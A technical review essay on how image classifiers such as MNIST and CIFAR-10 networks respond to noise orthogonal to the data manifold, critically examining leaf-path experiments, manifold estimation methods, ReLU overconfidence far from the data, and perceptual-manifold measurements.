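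This is an imperfect control for the MNIST experiment. Grementieri and Fioresi remove the whole span of gradients, but Balasubramanian and colleagues remove only one gradient, so the other class probabilities can change. Their correction step also pushes the image towards the source class, which makes the final picture partly an adversarial perturbation of the target. Even so, the result makes it hard to regard the kernel as a set of noise directions. Random paths that hold the output nearly constant produce static, but a path aimed at a target image can produce a clean picture of the wrong object.

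In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already found such images without following a path. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if a human would put it in a different class from the original but the network's output is the same. To produce these examples, they trained an invertible network, which turns an image of n numbers into n outputs and can be run backwards to recover the image. The first C outputs are the logits, and the classifier ignores the other n − C. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored outputs of another and ran the network backwards on the result.

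The resulting image has exactly the logits of the first image but looks like the second. The method worked on both MNIST and ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The invertible network classified ImageNet images about as accurately as the standard ResNet-18, with a top-1 error of 29.5% against 30.4%. An approximate version of the attack, which searches for matching logits by gradient descent, also succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-152.

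Jacobsen and colleagues show that a digit shares its output with images of other digits. This doesn't establish that a path through the kernel connects them, since a level set can have disconnected pieces. The ImageNet paths are some evidence that such images are connected, at least when only one class's confidence has to stay high.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame this excessive invariance on the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss. Once a network has found enough features to predict the label, the loss does not push it to use the rest. In a synthetic example, their network distinguished two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, of radius 1 and 10, with 100% accuracy. They could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

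Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained against small adversarial perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks. On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues found mixed results when they measured the average confidence in the source class over triangles formed by a source image and two of the final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, whose confidence on the source images also dropped.

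The inherited label hides this problem in the MNIST strips. When a 7 turns into static, it is debatable whether "7" is still the right answer. The classifier's unchanged answer would be plainly wrong if the 7 had become a legible 3, but moving the image in a random direction in 775 dimensions will almost never produce one.

### Paths along a leaf

To test whether two images share a leaf, Grementieri and Fioresi used the opposite projection. Starting from a source image, their algorithm computes the difference between the destination image and the current one and keeps only the component in the span of the gradients. It rescales this component to length 0.1, adds it to the current image and repeats. Each step therefore moves as directly towards the destination as it can while using only directions that can change the output.

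The algorithm connected pairs of test digits. The pairs shown took at most 5,000 steps, though others can need more. The intermediate images don't look like a cross-fade of the two digits. Some are ambiguous, and the classifier gives every class a low probability for them. The algorithm also reached mirror images of digits, chosen because they resemble the letters E and P, and a recognisable 5 appeared partway along one of these paths.

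From these results, Grementieri and Fioresi conjecture that all valid data lie on one leaf, the data leaf, and that each leaf has a constant amount of noise, with none on the data leaf. Tron and colleagues later use the term more cautiously, calling any leaf that contains at least one point of the dataset a data leaf, so a dataset can have many.

The paths between clean digits are weak evidence for a single leaf. Under the definition that Novelli and colleagues use, no leaf crosses a border between linear regions. These paths almost certainly crossed such borders, because two test digits would lie on the same flat sheet within one region only by coincidence.

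The lengths of the paths also suggest that they turn a lot. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, but 5,000 steps of length 0.1 add up to 500. The paths are long partly because the gradients span few dimensions. If the gradients captured no more of the direction to the destination than nine random dimensions would, each step would bring the image only about 0.011 closer, and covering a distance of 10 would take more than 900 steps. The algorithm also cannot correct a step that strays from the leaf, so small errors at the borders can build up over thousands of steps.

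### The failed return from a noisy image

Grementieri and Fioresi then took a noisy image from an orthogonal path and used the leaf algorithm to move it toward a clean test digit. After 10,000 iterations, it still hadn't reached the target. The noise pattern had stopped changing after about 5,000 iterations, and the final image showed the target digit with noise still present.

The construction does not guarantee this. If the gradients spanned unrelated random directions at each step, the algorithm would reduce every part of the difference between the images at a similar rate, including the noise. If the span never changed, the algorithm could alter only nine dimensions of the image, probably too few to turn one digit into another. The span changed enough over thousands of steps to cover the directions needed to redraw a digit, but it missed most of those needed to remove the noise.

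This makes the experiment stronger evidence than the orthogonal path, where the classifier's response was fixed in advance. It also reduces the concern that errors at the borders let the algorithm drift anywhere along the leaf paths. If they did, the algorithm should also have been able to remove the noise.

The algorithm's failure to find a path does not prove the impossibility that Grementieri and Fioresi claim. The algorithm is greedy and moves as directly as possible toward the destination at each step, so it gets stuck wherever the remaining difference lies entirely in the kernel, even if a detour along the leaves would lead to the clean digit.

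It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from training. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels, which may make a network's gradients smoother than static even before training. Repeating the return with random weights would separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning. It would also be useful to start from a digit with unprojected noise, because the noise on an orthogonal path has already had its most visible components removed. If the return from unprojected noise failed with the trained network but succeeded with the untrained one, that would be good evidence that the network had learned in training to separate digits from static.

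### Limits of the evidence

All of these findings rest on example images. Neither the preprint nor the journal version reports average confidence or accuracy over the test set at any distance from the starting digit, or the share of attempted leaf paths that succeeded. The journal version makes broader claims in its captions, including that any two MNIST images "appear to be connected" by a path on one leaf, but adds no measurements for them. A curve of confidence against distance for the whole test set, with and without projection, would have been easy to produce.

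There is even less evidence from photographs. Grementieri and Fioresi used a deeper convolutional network, similar to VGG-11, to build leaf paths between CIFAR-10 images, and found the paths hard to interpret and very similar to interpolations. A half-and-half blend of two photographs isn't a realistic photograph, so a leaf that contained such blends would be a poor model of the data manifold. The paths may resemble interpolations because the gradients turn so quickly from step to step that the path averages out to a straight line. In that case, the leaf algorithm might reach almost any image, and a connection between two photographs would mean little. Trying to return from a noisy image would test this, but they report no such attempts, and no orthogonal paths, for CIFAR-10. Their suggestion that a system could reject inputs far from the data leaf therefore has no support beyond MNIST.

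### An unchanged label and growing errors

Tron and Fioresi make two claims about orthogonal paths that seem to conflict. They write in the body of their paper that such a path leaves the predicted probability and label unchanged, but they write in the conclusion that moving in the orthogonal directions leads to "greater and greater classification errors".

The two statements are consistent if they use different standards for the correct answer. As the digit disappears, an unchanged prediction still matches the label inherited from the original image, but it becomes less and less defensible given what a person would see.

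Alternatively, the predictions may have changed on longer paths because of errors at the borders between regions. Tron and Fioresi don't define or count the errors, so their paper doesn't show which explanation is correct. Recording the predicted class at every step would settle this. If the class never changes, the growing errors come entirely from the choice of label.

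## Noise orthogonal to a manifold estimated from the data

Grementieri and Fioresi choose the directions of their orthogonal paths from the classifier's gradients, so its output stays nearly constant along those paths. Directions computed from the data instead can be at any angle to the gradients, so the output may change at the first step.

For example, the gap between the logits of the earlier two-input classifier is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and at (1, 0) it chooses class 1 with 95.3% confidence. If all its training data lie on the x₁ axis, the data manifold is that line and the orthogonal direction is (0, 1). Moving one unit orthogonally from (1, 0) to (1, −1) reduces the gap to −1 and the probability of class 1 to 26.9%.

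The training data do not determine the weight of 4 on x₂, because x₂ is zero for every training input and any other weight would give the same outputs. Gradient descent alone would leave this weight at its random starting value, while weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would bring it towards zero. This classifier's response to orthogonal noise therefore depends on its starting weights and training rule, and cannot be inferred from its accuracy on the data.

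Nonlinear networks can have the same problem. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) constructed classification problems that an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer network solves without error. The network's gradient is tangent to the data manifold for about half of the data and orthogonal to it for the other half.

For slight noise with variance σ² per pixel value, the expected squared change in an output f is about σ²‖∇f‖². Removing the tangential part of the noise leaves σ² times the squared length of the gradient's orthogonal part. The share of the response that comes from orthogonal noise is therefore

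ρ = ‖orthogonal part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this equality to link a classifier's stability off the manifold to the direction of its gradient. ρ is zero by construction on the manifold that Grementieri and Fioresi define, but on a data manifold one has to measure it, which requires estimating the directions orthogonal to the manifold.

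### A single direction from the covariance matrix

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning*, look for one direction at right angles to the whole dataset. They subtract the average image from each of the N images to get differences y₁, …, y_N, and choose the direction U of length one that minimises

(y₁ · U)² + … + (y_N · U)²

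This sum measures how far the data spread along U. It equals UᵀSU, where S = y₁y₁ᵀ + … + y_Ny_Nᵀ, so the best U is the eigenvector of S with the smallest eigenvalue. Dividing S by N gives the covariance matrix, which has the same eigenvectors. Ma and colleagues then shift the dataset X to X + LU, which adds the same pattern to every image.

If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, all the images lie in a flat sheet and U is orthogonal to it everywhere. On a curved manifold, there may be no direction that is orthogonal at every point. Points spaced evenly around a circle spread equally in all directions, so the method's choice of U is arbitrary. Any U it returns is orthogonal to the circle at two points and tangent to it at two others. Stanczuk and colleagues used a harder example, the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) in 100 dimensions, which also spreads equally in all directions over a full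 period of t. A standard covariance-based method estimated that the curve had 98 dimensions, while their diffusion-based method correctly estimated one.

MNIST has no spread in some directions because some pixels near the edge are black in every image. Any pattern confined to these pixels has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. There are infinitely many such patterns, so which ones are used depends on the software. Moving an image along any of them doesn't change the digit's strokes.

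It is therefore surprising that, according to Ma and colleagues, people can hardly recognise the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images once L reaches about 2% of the largest eigenvalue. The MNIST digits may have faded because the plotting software rescaled the brightness to fit a very bright border. In CIFAR-10 photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the pattern with the least spread is probably a fine one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Ma and colleagues avoid random noise because they cannot control its direction, although nearly all of it is orthogonal to a low-dimensional manifold.

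The 2% figure is also hard to interpret. L is a length, but an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is a variance, which scales as length squared, so the relative size of the shift depends on the brightness scale, which Ma and colleagues don't give. With brightness from 0 to 1, the largest eigenvalue for MNIST is about 5, so the rule gives a shift of length 0.1. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is less than 0.4% of the brightness range per pixel, too little to notice. With brightness from 0 to 255, the same rule gives a length of about 6,500, or roughly 230 per pixel, which could hide the digit completely. Their formula for images also uses S without dividing by N, which would make L another 60,000 times longer on MNIST.

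### Accuracy after the shift

Ma and colleagues show examples of shifted images that a ResNet-18 still classifies correctly with high confidence. But their accuracy figures come from shifting the network's features, the numbers that its last layer converts into logits. They computed the features of all the images, found the direction in which these varied least, and shifted every image's features along it. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.04% on CIFAR-10 and 0.49% on MNIST, and the network remained accurate on every class.

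They conclude that the network is far superior to humans on such noise, but shifting a list of features is different from making an image unreadable. Noise in the pixels could move the features in many other directions.

Some of the stability may also follow from the construction. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 is linear, so the logit of class i is sᵢ = wᵢ · z + bᵢ, where z is the list of features and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned. Adding LU to z adds L(wᵢ · U) to that logit for every image. The experiment therefore tests only ten fixed offsets, one per class, no matter how many images it includes.

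These offsets should also be small, because gradient descent changes wᵢ only by adding multiples of the training features. If the features hardly extend along U, training hardly changes wᵢ in that direction, and weight decay shrinks its initial component there. Srinivas and colleagues make this argument for linear models in general, concluding that with weight decay the weights end up in the span of the data, so noise orthogonal to that span has no effect.

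Testing on the images themselves would be fairer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so a filter that detects pen strokes also responds to a pattern in the border. Measuring accuracy on shifted images for many choices of U would show whether the network ignores such patterns.

### Rare classes fail first

Ma and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 200 times as many images as the smallest. The network classified its training images accurately in all ten classes. They then shifted the features of these images by increasing amounts, up to 5% of the largest eigenvalue. Accuracy fell earlier and faster on the rare classes than on the common ones.

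To measure this unevenness, they define an imbalance factor for robustness, or RIF. Let Aᵢ be the accuracy on class i before the shift and Aᵢ′ the accuracy after it. Then

RIF = max(Aᵢ − Aᵢ′) − min(Aᵢ − Aᵢ′)

If the worst-affected class loses 40 percentage points and the least affected loses 2, RIF is 38 points. If every class loses 50 points, RIF is zero, so a low value doesn't mean the classifier is robust. On the unbalanced dataset, RIF increased with L.

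A shift along one direction cannot show why the rare classes fail first. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so −U is equally valid, and using it reverses all ten offsets. If the rare classes fail because the gaps between their logits are small, they should fail in both directions, but if they fail because the offsets happen to lower their logits, reversing the sign should help them. Ma and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two directions, but they use the result to motivate a training method that perturbs the features of rare classes.

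### Tangent spaces from a decoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into k numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. Varying the k numbers moves the decoder's output over a surface of at most k dimensions, which serves as an estimate of the data manifold. Unlike the covariance method, this allows the tangent directions to differ from image to image. The derivatives of the rebuilt image with respect to the k numbers are tangent vectors, and together they form the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J, an n × k matrix. If these columns are independent, the matrix

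P = I − J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

removes the tangential part of any noise vector.

A variational autoencoder is trained to keep its compressed codes close to a simple known distribution, so that one can draw new codes and decode them into new images. Bordt and colleagues trained one on MNIST and used it to generate a new dataset of 32-by-32 digits, which they labeled with a classifier trained to reproduce the original labels. Every image in this dataset lies on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional input space, so the tangent directions are exact.

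They then trained a small convolutional network on these digits, with a test accuracy above 99%, and projected the gradient of its top logit onto the tangent space. They report the length of the projection as a fraction of the gradient's full length. For a random vector, this fraction is about √(k/n), or 0.1. The last two columns of the table follow from the average fractions by Pythagoras's theorem:

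| Gradient | Tangential fraction | ρ | Effect of a typical tangent step relative to an orthogonal step of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.31 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.68 | 0.54 | 9.3 |

The ordinary network is less sensitive to orthogonal noise than to tangential noise of the same size. But there are 1,014 orthogonal directions and only 10 tangent ones, so the orthogonal directions still account for about 90% of the network's squared response to small random noise. Removing the tangential part of the noise would reduce the typical change in the logit by only about 5%.

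During training, the tangential fraction started at the level of a random vector, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. With adversarial training, it did not decline. The fraction also fell when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds orthogonal dimensions but leaves the manifold's structure unchanged. They conjecture that aligning gradients with the manifold is harder when the manifold's dimension k is a smaller share of the input dimension n.

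### Decoders for photographs

This method is harder to apply to photographs because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, the best image generators of this type need codes almost as long as the image itself. If k is close to n, nearly every direction counts as tangent and almost no orthogonal noise is left to test. For CIFAR-10, they therefore passed the photographs through an autoencoder with k = 144 and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. In the examples from their user study, the average tangential fraction of the gradient was 0.27, against about 0.22 for a random vector, which means a tangent step had about 1.3 times the effect of an orthogonal one.

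Srinivas and colleagues trained their classifiers on CIFAR-10 itself and used an autoencoder with k = 128 only to estimate the tangent space at each image. They added random perturbations of a fixed length, either tangent or orthogonal, and measured how much the class probabilities changed. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less stable under orthogonal perturbations than under tangent ones.

Networks trained for robustness became more stable under orthogonal perturbations, while their response to tangent perturbations at first stayed about the same. With very strong robustness training, they also became insensitive to tangent perturbations, and their accuracy fell steeply. This pattern held across three robust training objectives.

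This is good evidence that stability off the data manifold isn't a general property of classifiers. It is less clear whether the perturbations represent noise. A 128-number code can't reproduce all the fine texture of a photograph, so some real texture counts as off-manifold. A classifier trained on photographs may have learned to use that texture. A classifier trained on reconstructions never sees it, which may be why Bordt and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction. They also measured logit gradients, while Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in probability after a step of finite length.

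### Manifolds known because the data were synthesised

The error in an estimated manifold can be measured only when the true manifold is known. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, tested several generative models on data of this kind. In one example, they drew 10,000 points close to a circle, most of them in its upper half. The curve learned by their own method followed the circle there but departed from it in the lower half, where training points were sparse. Orthogonal directions computed from the learned curve would therefore be least reliable for the rarest inputs.

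A model that generates realistic samples may not have learned the manifold accurately. Brehmer and Cranmer trained models on 100,000 points from a curved two-dimensional surface in three dimensions. The points generated by one model were on average only 0.006 from the true surface, but projecting test points onto the surface it had learned gave an average error of 1.253. The best models had errors of 0.002 to 0.003 on both measures.

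They also assume that the manifold is connected and that one coordinate system covers it. Handwritten digits may well violate this assumption, since a 1 and an 8 may not belong to the same connected piece. A decoder with one continuous code space has to join the pieces, and the images it produces between them may not resemble any digit.

Koulakis and Seibold compute the tangent directions of their dSprites images without a learned model. They render a shape twice, with one control, such as its horizontal position, set slightly above and then slightly below its current value. Dividing the difference between the images by the difference between the two values gives an approximate tangent vector. The error shrinks with the square of the step as long as the images vary smoothly.

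This works only for manifolds of up to four or five dimensions, because the number of images grows exponentially with the number of controls. With 20 settings per control, five controls require 3.2 million images and ten require about 10 trillion. Very small steps also cause errors unless the image resolution increases as the steps shrink, because a shape drawn in pixels doesn't change smoothly at scales much smaller than a pixel. Koulakis and Seibold suggest using their images to study classifiers but don't test any.

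### How many samples an estimate needs

Koulakis and Seibold used their known manifolds to test how well a manifold can be recovered from sampled points. They fitted local planes to samples of different sizes and recorded the largest distance from the true manifold to the fitted one. This error fell roughly as N^(−1/k), where N is the number of points in the sample. The error of a variational autoencoder fell at a similar rate or more slowly.

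A theorem by Genovese and colleagues gives a faster rate for the best possible method in the worst case, N^(−2/(k+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Under either rate, the number of pixels doesn't affect the exponent, but the manifold's dimension matters enormously:

| Manifold dimension (k) | Increase in samples needed to halve the error, local planes | Increase needed at the best worst-case rate |
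|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 2,048 times |
| 130 | about 10³⁹ times | about 10²⁰ times |

Collecting more handwritten digits could improve an estimate of their manifold if it has about ten dimensions, but would hardly help if it has 130, unless real digits are much more regular than the worst case. The rates describe the error in the manifold's position at its worst-fitted point, so the average error may be smaller. But tangent directions are usually harder to estimate than positions, because they depend on small differences between nearby points.

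### Orthogonal directions from diffusion models

Researchers can use diffusion models to find orthogonal directions without choosing k in advance. These models learn the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy data. Stanczuk and colleagues add slight noise to an image 4n times, which makes 3,136 copies of an MNIST digit, and compute the score at each copy. They collect these vectors in a matrix and use a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the vectors point along them. The directions ranked above the largest drop in strength are approximately orthogonal to the manifold, and the rest are approximately tangent to it.

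In a 100-dimensional space, this method estimated 11 dimensions for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one, so it misassigned about one direction in each case. The method is local, and it distinguished the two spheres in a dataset that combined a 10-dimensional and a 30-dimensional one. Errors arise if the model has learned the score imperfectly, or if the added noise is large enough that the manifold curves noticeably within the range of the noise.

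*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) derives the tangent and orthogonal directions from the Jacobian of the score at a single point. In the ideal case, the eigenvalues are large in orthogonal directions and small in tangent ones. The Jacobian of a network that learns the score directly isn't exactly symmetric, so its eigenvectors may not be exactly perpendicular. According to the paper, the learned score at zero noise is also typically poor away from the data manifold. This would be a problem for an orthogonal path that recomputes its directions at every step, because the path soon leaves the region where the score is reliable. A straight line along a direction found at the clean image avoids this problem.

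No published study appears to have tested a classifier on noise built from these directions. There also seem to be no measurements from 2025 or 2026 that compare tangent and orthogonal noise on image classifiers much larger than ResNet-18. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, argues that pixelation, strong blur and strong changes of colour or brightness move an image mostly at right angles to the manifold of real images. This may be right for pixelation, but many real photographs are badly out of focus, so a strongly blurred image could still be close to the manifold.

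### Noise on a known distractor

Srinivas and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't require an estimate of the manifold. They built images of 56 by 28 pixels, each with an MNIST digit in one half and the letter "A" in the other, and chose at random which was on top. They call the digit the signal because it determines the label, and the letter, which is the same in every image, the distractor. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially on these images, then added noise to only the digit or only the letter.

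The ordinary network was more stable when the noise was on the letter, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network. Noise on either part takes the image off the data manifold, since no real image in this dataset has a damaged "A". The networks' responses therefore depend on whether the noise affects the part that determines the label, not just on whether the image is off the manifold.

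The comparison is limited because Srinivas and colleagues report the ratio between the two kinds of stability, which can rise either because a network ignores the letter better or because it reacts more to a damaged digit. A fixed letter is also about the easiest distractor to ignore. They acknowledge that ordinary MNIST has no such distractor, and that in datasets with many varied classes even the background can help predict the label.

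They also prove that an ideal classifier, which knows the true distribution of each class, would ignore the distractor. By Bayes's rule, if all classes are equally common, its gradient for class i is

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

The distractor contributes the same amount, d, to ∇log p(x|j) for every class. Since the probabilities sum to one, its total contribution is d − d = 0.

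The same cancellation can apply to orthogonal noise. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) shows that if the data lie in a flat subspace, the score of the noisy data splits into a part within the subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part depends only on the noise level and the input's displacement from the subspace. If all classes lie in the same subspace, this part is identical for every class and cancels. An ideal classifier for the noisy data would then give an input the same probabilities however far it moves orthogonally to the subspace.

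If the classes lie on different surfaces, the orthogonal parts no longer cancel. Suppose one class fills the line x₂ = 0 evenly and another fills the line x₂ = 1, with equal noise around both. An input that starts on the first line and moves 0.6 units at right angles to it, toward the second, ends up closer to the second line. An ideal classifier would then change its prediction, because the input's new position is evidence for the second class.

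## Why confidence can stay high far from the data

As the two-input classifier showed, the training data can leave a classifier's response to off-manifold noise undetermined. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability the network gives to an image's label, so the network's predictions on static don't affect the loss.

Training a network to be uncertain just outside the data doesn't necessarily make it uncertain farther away. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network on two clusters of points in the plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They added points just outside the clusters and trained the network to give both classes equal probability there. The network was still highly confident at many points farther away, in a square that ran from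 −50 to 50 on each axis. Sigmoid networks behaved similarly, though they were highly confident at fewer of the distant points.

### Confidence along an endless ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence is nearly unavoidable for ReLU networks if the input can move far enough. Multiplying an input x by a factor α moves it along a ray from the origin. If no two classes have the same logit gradient in any linear region, then for almost every x, the predicted probability of one class tends to one as α grows.

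The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, which means that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it. After finitely many border crossings, the ray stays in one region for good.
2. In that last region, the logit of class i is α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ is its gradient and aᵢ is a constant.
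3. Let k be the class with the largest vᵢ · x. Its probability is

pₖ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ≠ₖ exp(−α(vₖ − vᵢ) · x + aᵢ − aₖ))

Each (vₖ − vᵢ) · x is positive, so every exponential tends to zero and pₖ tends to one.

The last step requires a single leading class. Two classes with different gradients tie only if x lies on a flat sheet with no volume, which is why the result holds for "almost every x". Two classes with identical gradients tie throughout the region, and if they share the lead, neither probability approaches 100%, as Vernekar and colleagues point out. If their constants differ by 1, for example, their probabilities settle at 73.1% and 26.9%. Gradients are also identical in a region where every unit of the last hidden layer is inactive, because they are all zero and the output is constant. Hein and colleagues think that identical gradients are very unlikely in a normally trained network,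 and they would affect only the rays that end in a region where they occur.

In the two-input classifier, doubling the input (1, 0) doubles the logit gap and raises the confidence from 95.3% to 99.8%. Along the ray through (4, −3), the gap is zero at every distance, so the confidence stays at 50%. This ray is one of the theorem's exceptions because it lies in the kernel.

The argument also applies to a straight line that starts at a clean image and follows a fixed noise direction. Far enough along such a line, the classifier will almost always become certain of some class, though not necessarily the original one. The argument doesn't apply to an orthogonal path, because its direction is recomputed to keep the gaps constant.

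Softmax alone doesn't cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training point xₗ. These terms all vanish far from the data, so the logits become equal and each of K classes gets a probability of 1/K. Let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

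r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 brings every probability within one percentage point of 10%.

### Noise inside the valid pixel range

Pixel values have limits, so an image can't follow a ray forever. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a digit with even one fully white pixel can't be scaled up at all. The theorem also gives no general distance at which confidence becomes high. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, so one has to measure confidence inside the valid range.

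In one study, researchers made noise images by blurring static or shuffled training images and stretching the result to fill the range from 0 to 1. In a separate test, they multiplied uniform static, in which every value is random between 0 and 1, by increasing factors to find the smallest one that raised the classifier's confidence to 99.9%. They also clipped the scaled static back into the valid range and counted how often the confidence exceeded 95%.

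| Training set | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on blurred noise | Median scaling factor for 99.9% confidence | Clipped static above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Confidence on blurred noise is lower than on test images but far above an even split across classes, which would be 1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the others. Confidence on clipped static is higher still, but clipping makes this noise unusual. CIFAR-10 static is multiplied by 8.1 before clipping, which pushes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 above 1 about 88% of the time. The clipped image is therefore mostly at full brightness, with some darker values scattered through it.

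Hein and colleagues also searched near each blurred noise image for the input that gave the most confident prediction, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The mean confidence rose to 100.0% for all four networks, including the MNIST network, which had low average confidence on the original noise images. The altered images still looked like noise.

### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how widely such confident predictions extend through input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all valid images to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" includes any cat photograph or image of static that the network labels "cat" with that confidence.

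To sample this set, they start from uniform static and repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen class fastest. After each change they clip the pixel values to the valid range, and they stop when the probability passes 0.9. From up to a million samples they compute the covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, and summarise it by the participation ratio:

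PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The ratio is n if the samples spread equally in all n directions and 1 if they vary along only one. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

| Network | Dimensions of input space (n) | Ratio for real images of one class | Ratio for the perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
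| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The threshold for ImageNet was 0.8. CLIP matches images with text descriptions and has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between image and description. A second estimator, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave a dimension of at least 500 for the wide ResNet's perceptual manifolds and about 20 for real CIFAR-10 images.

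The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues obtained them. It is not a dimension in the sense used for the data manifold. A network's output varies continuously, so an image with confidence strictly above 90% has a small neighbourhood in which confidence also exceeds 90%. Any non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10, even for the most robust network.

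Because each sample starts as noise, it may keep most of the noise's spread. For N samples of independent noise in n dimensions, the participation ratio is about n/(1 + n/N). With a million samples, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The values reported for the two ordinary networks are too close to these to distinguish from those of unaltered noise.

This makes sense if the search hardly moves the images, and the distances Salvatore and colleagues measured support that explanation. The squared distance from the starting static to the final image fell towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios. For those with the lowest ratios, it was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two independent static images. Some of the final images for the most robust networks showed recognisable horses and dogs.

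For ordinary networks, then, almost any static image is close to another that the network confidently assigns to whichever class one chooses. Small, deliberate changes move noise images into a class's perceptual manifold, but the study doesn't show that unaltered static is usually inside. For CLIP, unaltered static is clearly outside, since its similarity to a short description is about 0.25 and the threshold is 0.6. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3, so an ordinary photograph of a cat would also fall outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for "cat". A meaningless string of letters gave about the same participation ratio as real descriptions, as one would expect if the ratio mostly reflects the starting noise.

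Salvatore and colleagues describe a perceptual manifold with a ratio of 3,060 as filling nearly all of image space. This can't be literally true of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, because no image can have two class probabilities above 0.9. The ten sets therefore don't overlap, and on average each occupies at most a tenth of image space. Counting how many unaltered static images pass the 0.9 threshold would measure the sets' combined volume directly.

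### The output is less stable on static than on digits

The earlier comparison of MNIST digits with uniform static was part of a wider test. Tron and Fioresi computed the eigenvalues of the local data matrix G for their MNIST network at 10,000 images from each of six datasets. The table gives the medians of the logarithms of the largest and ninth-largest eigenvalues:

| Images | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Ninth eigenvalue (log) |
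|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | −3.10 | −13.40 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.09 | −12.56 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.34 | −11.17 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.57 | −11.54 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 0.67 | −9.34 |
| Uniform static | 1.17 | −6.66 |

The classifier's output is most stable on digits and least stable on static. Tron and Fioresi report that the very small eigenvalues around digits appear only during training. If the logarithms are base ten, a step of length 0.1 in the most sensitive direction changes the output by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.07 at a typical static image and about 0.000004 at a typical digit.

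The exact ratio is uncertain. Tron and Fioresi don't state the base of their logarithms, and if they used natural logarithms, the largest eigenvalue on static would be only about 70 times that on digits, instead of nearly 20,000 times. They also list a trace for static that is lower than the largest eigenvalue. This can't happen at any one image, because the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues and none of them is negative. The ordering of digits and static is probably more reliable than the size of the difference.

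Large eigenvalues on static images fit well with the perceptual manifold results. If the output changes quickly around static, a short search can raise the probability of almost any class above 0.9. Small changes to a static image may therefore easily produce high confidence or remove it.

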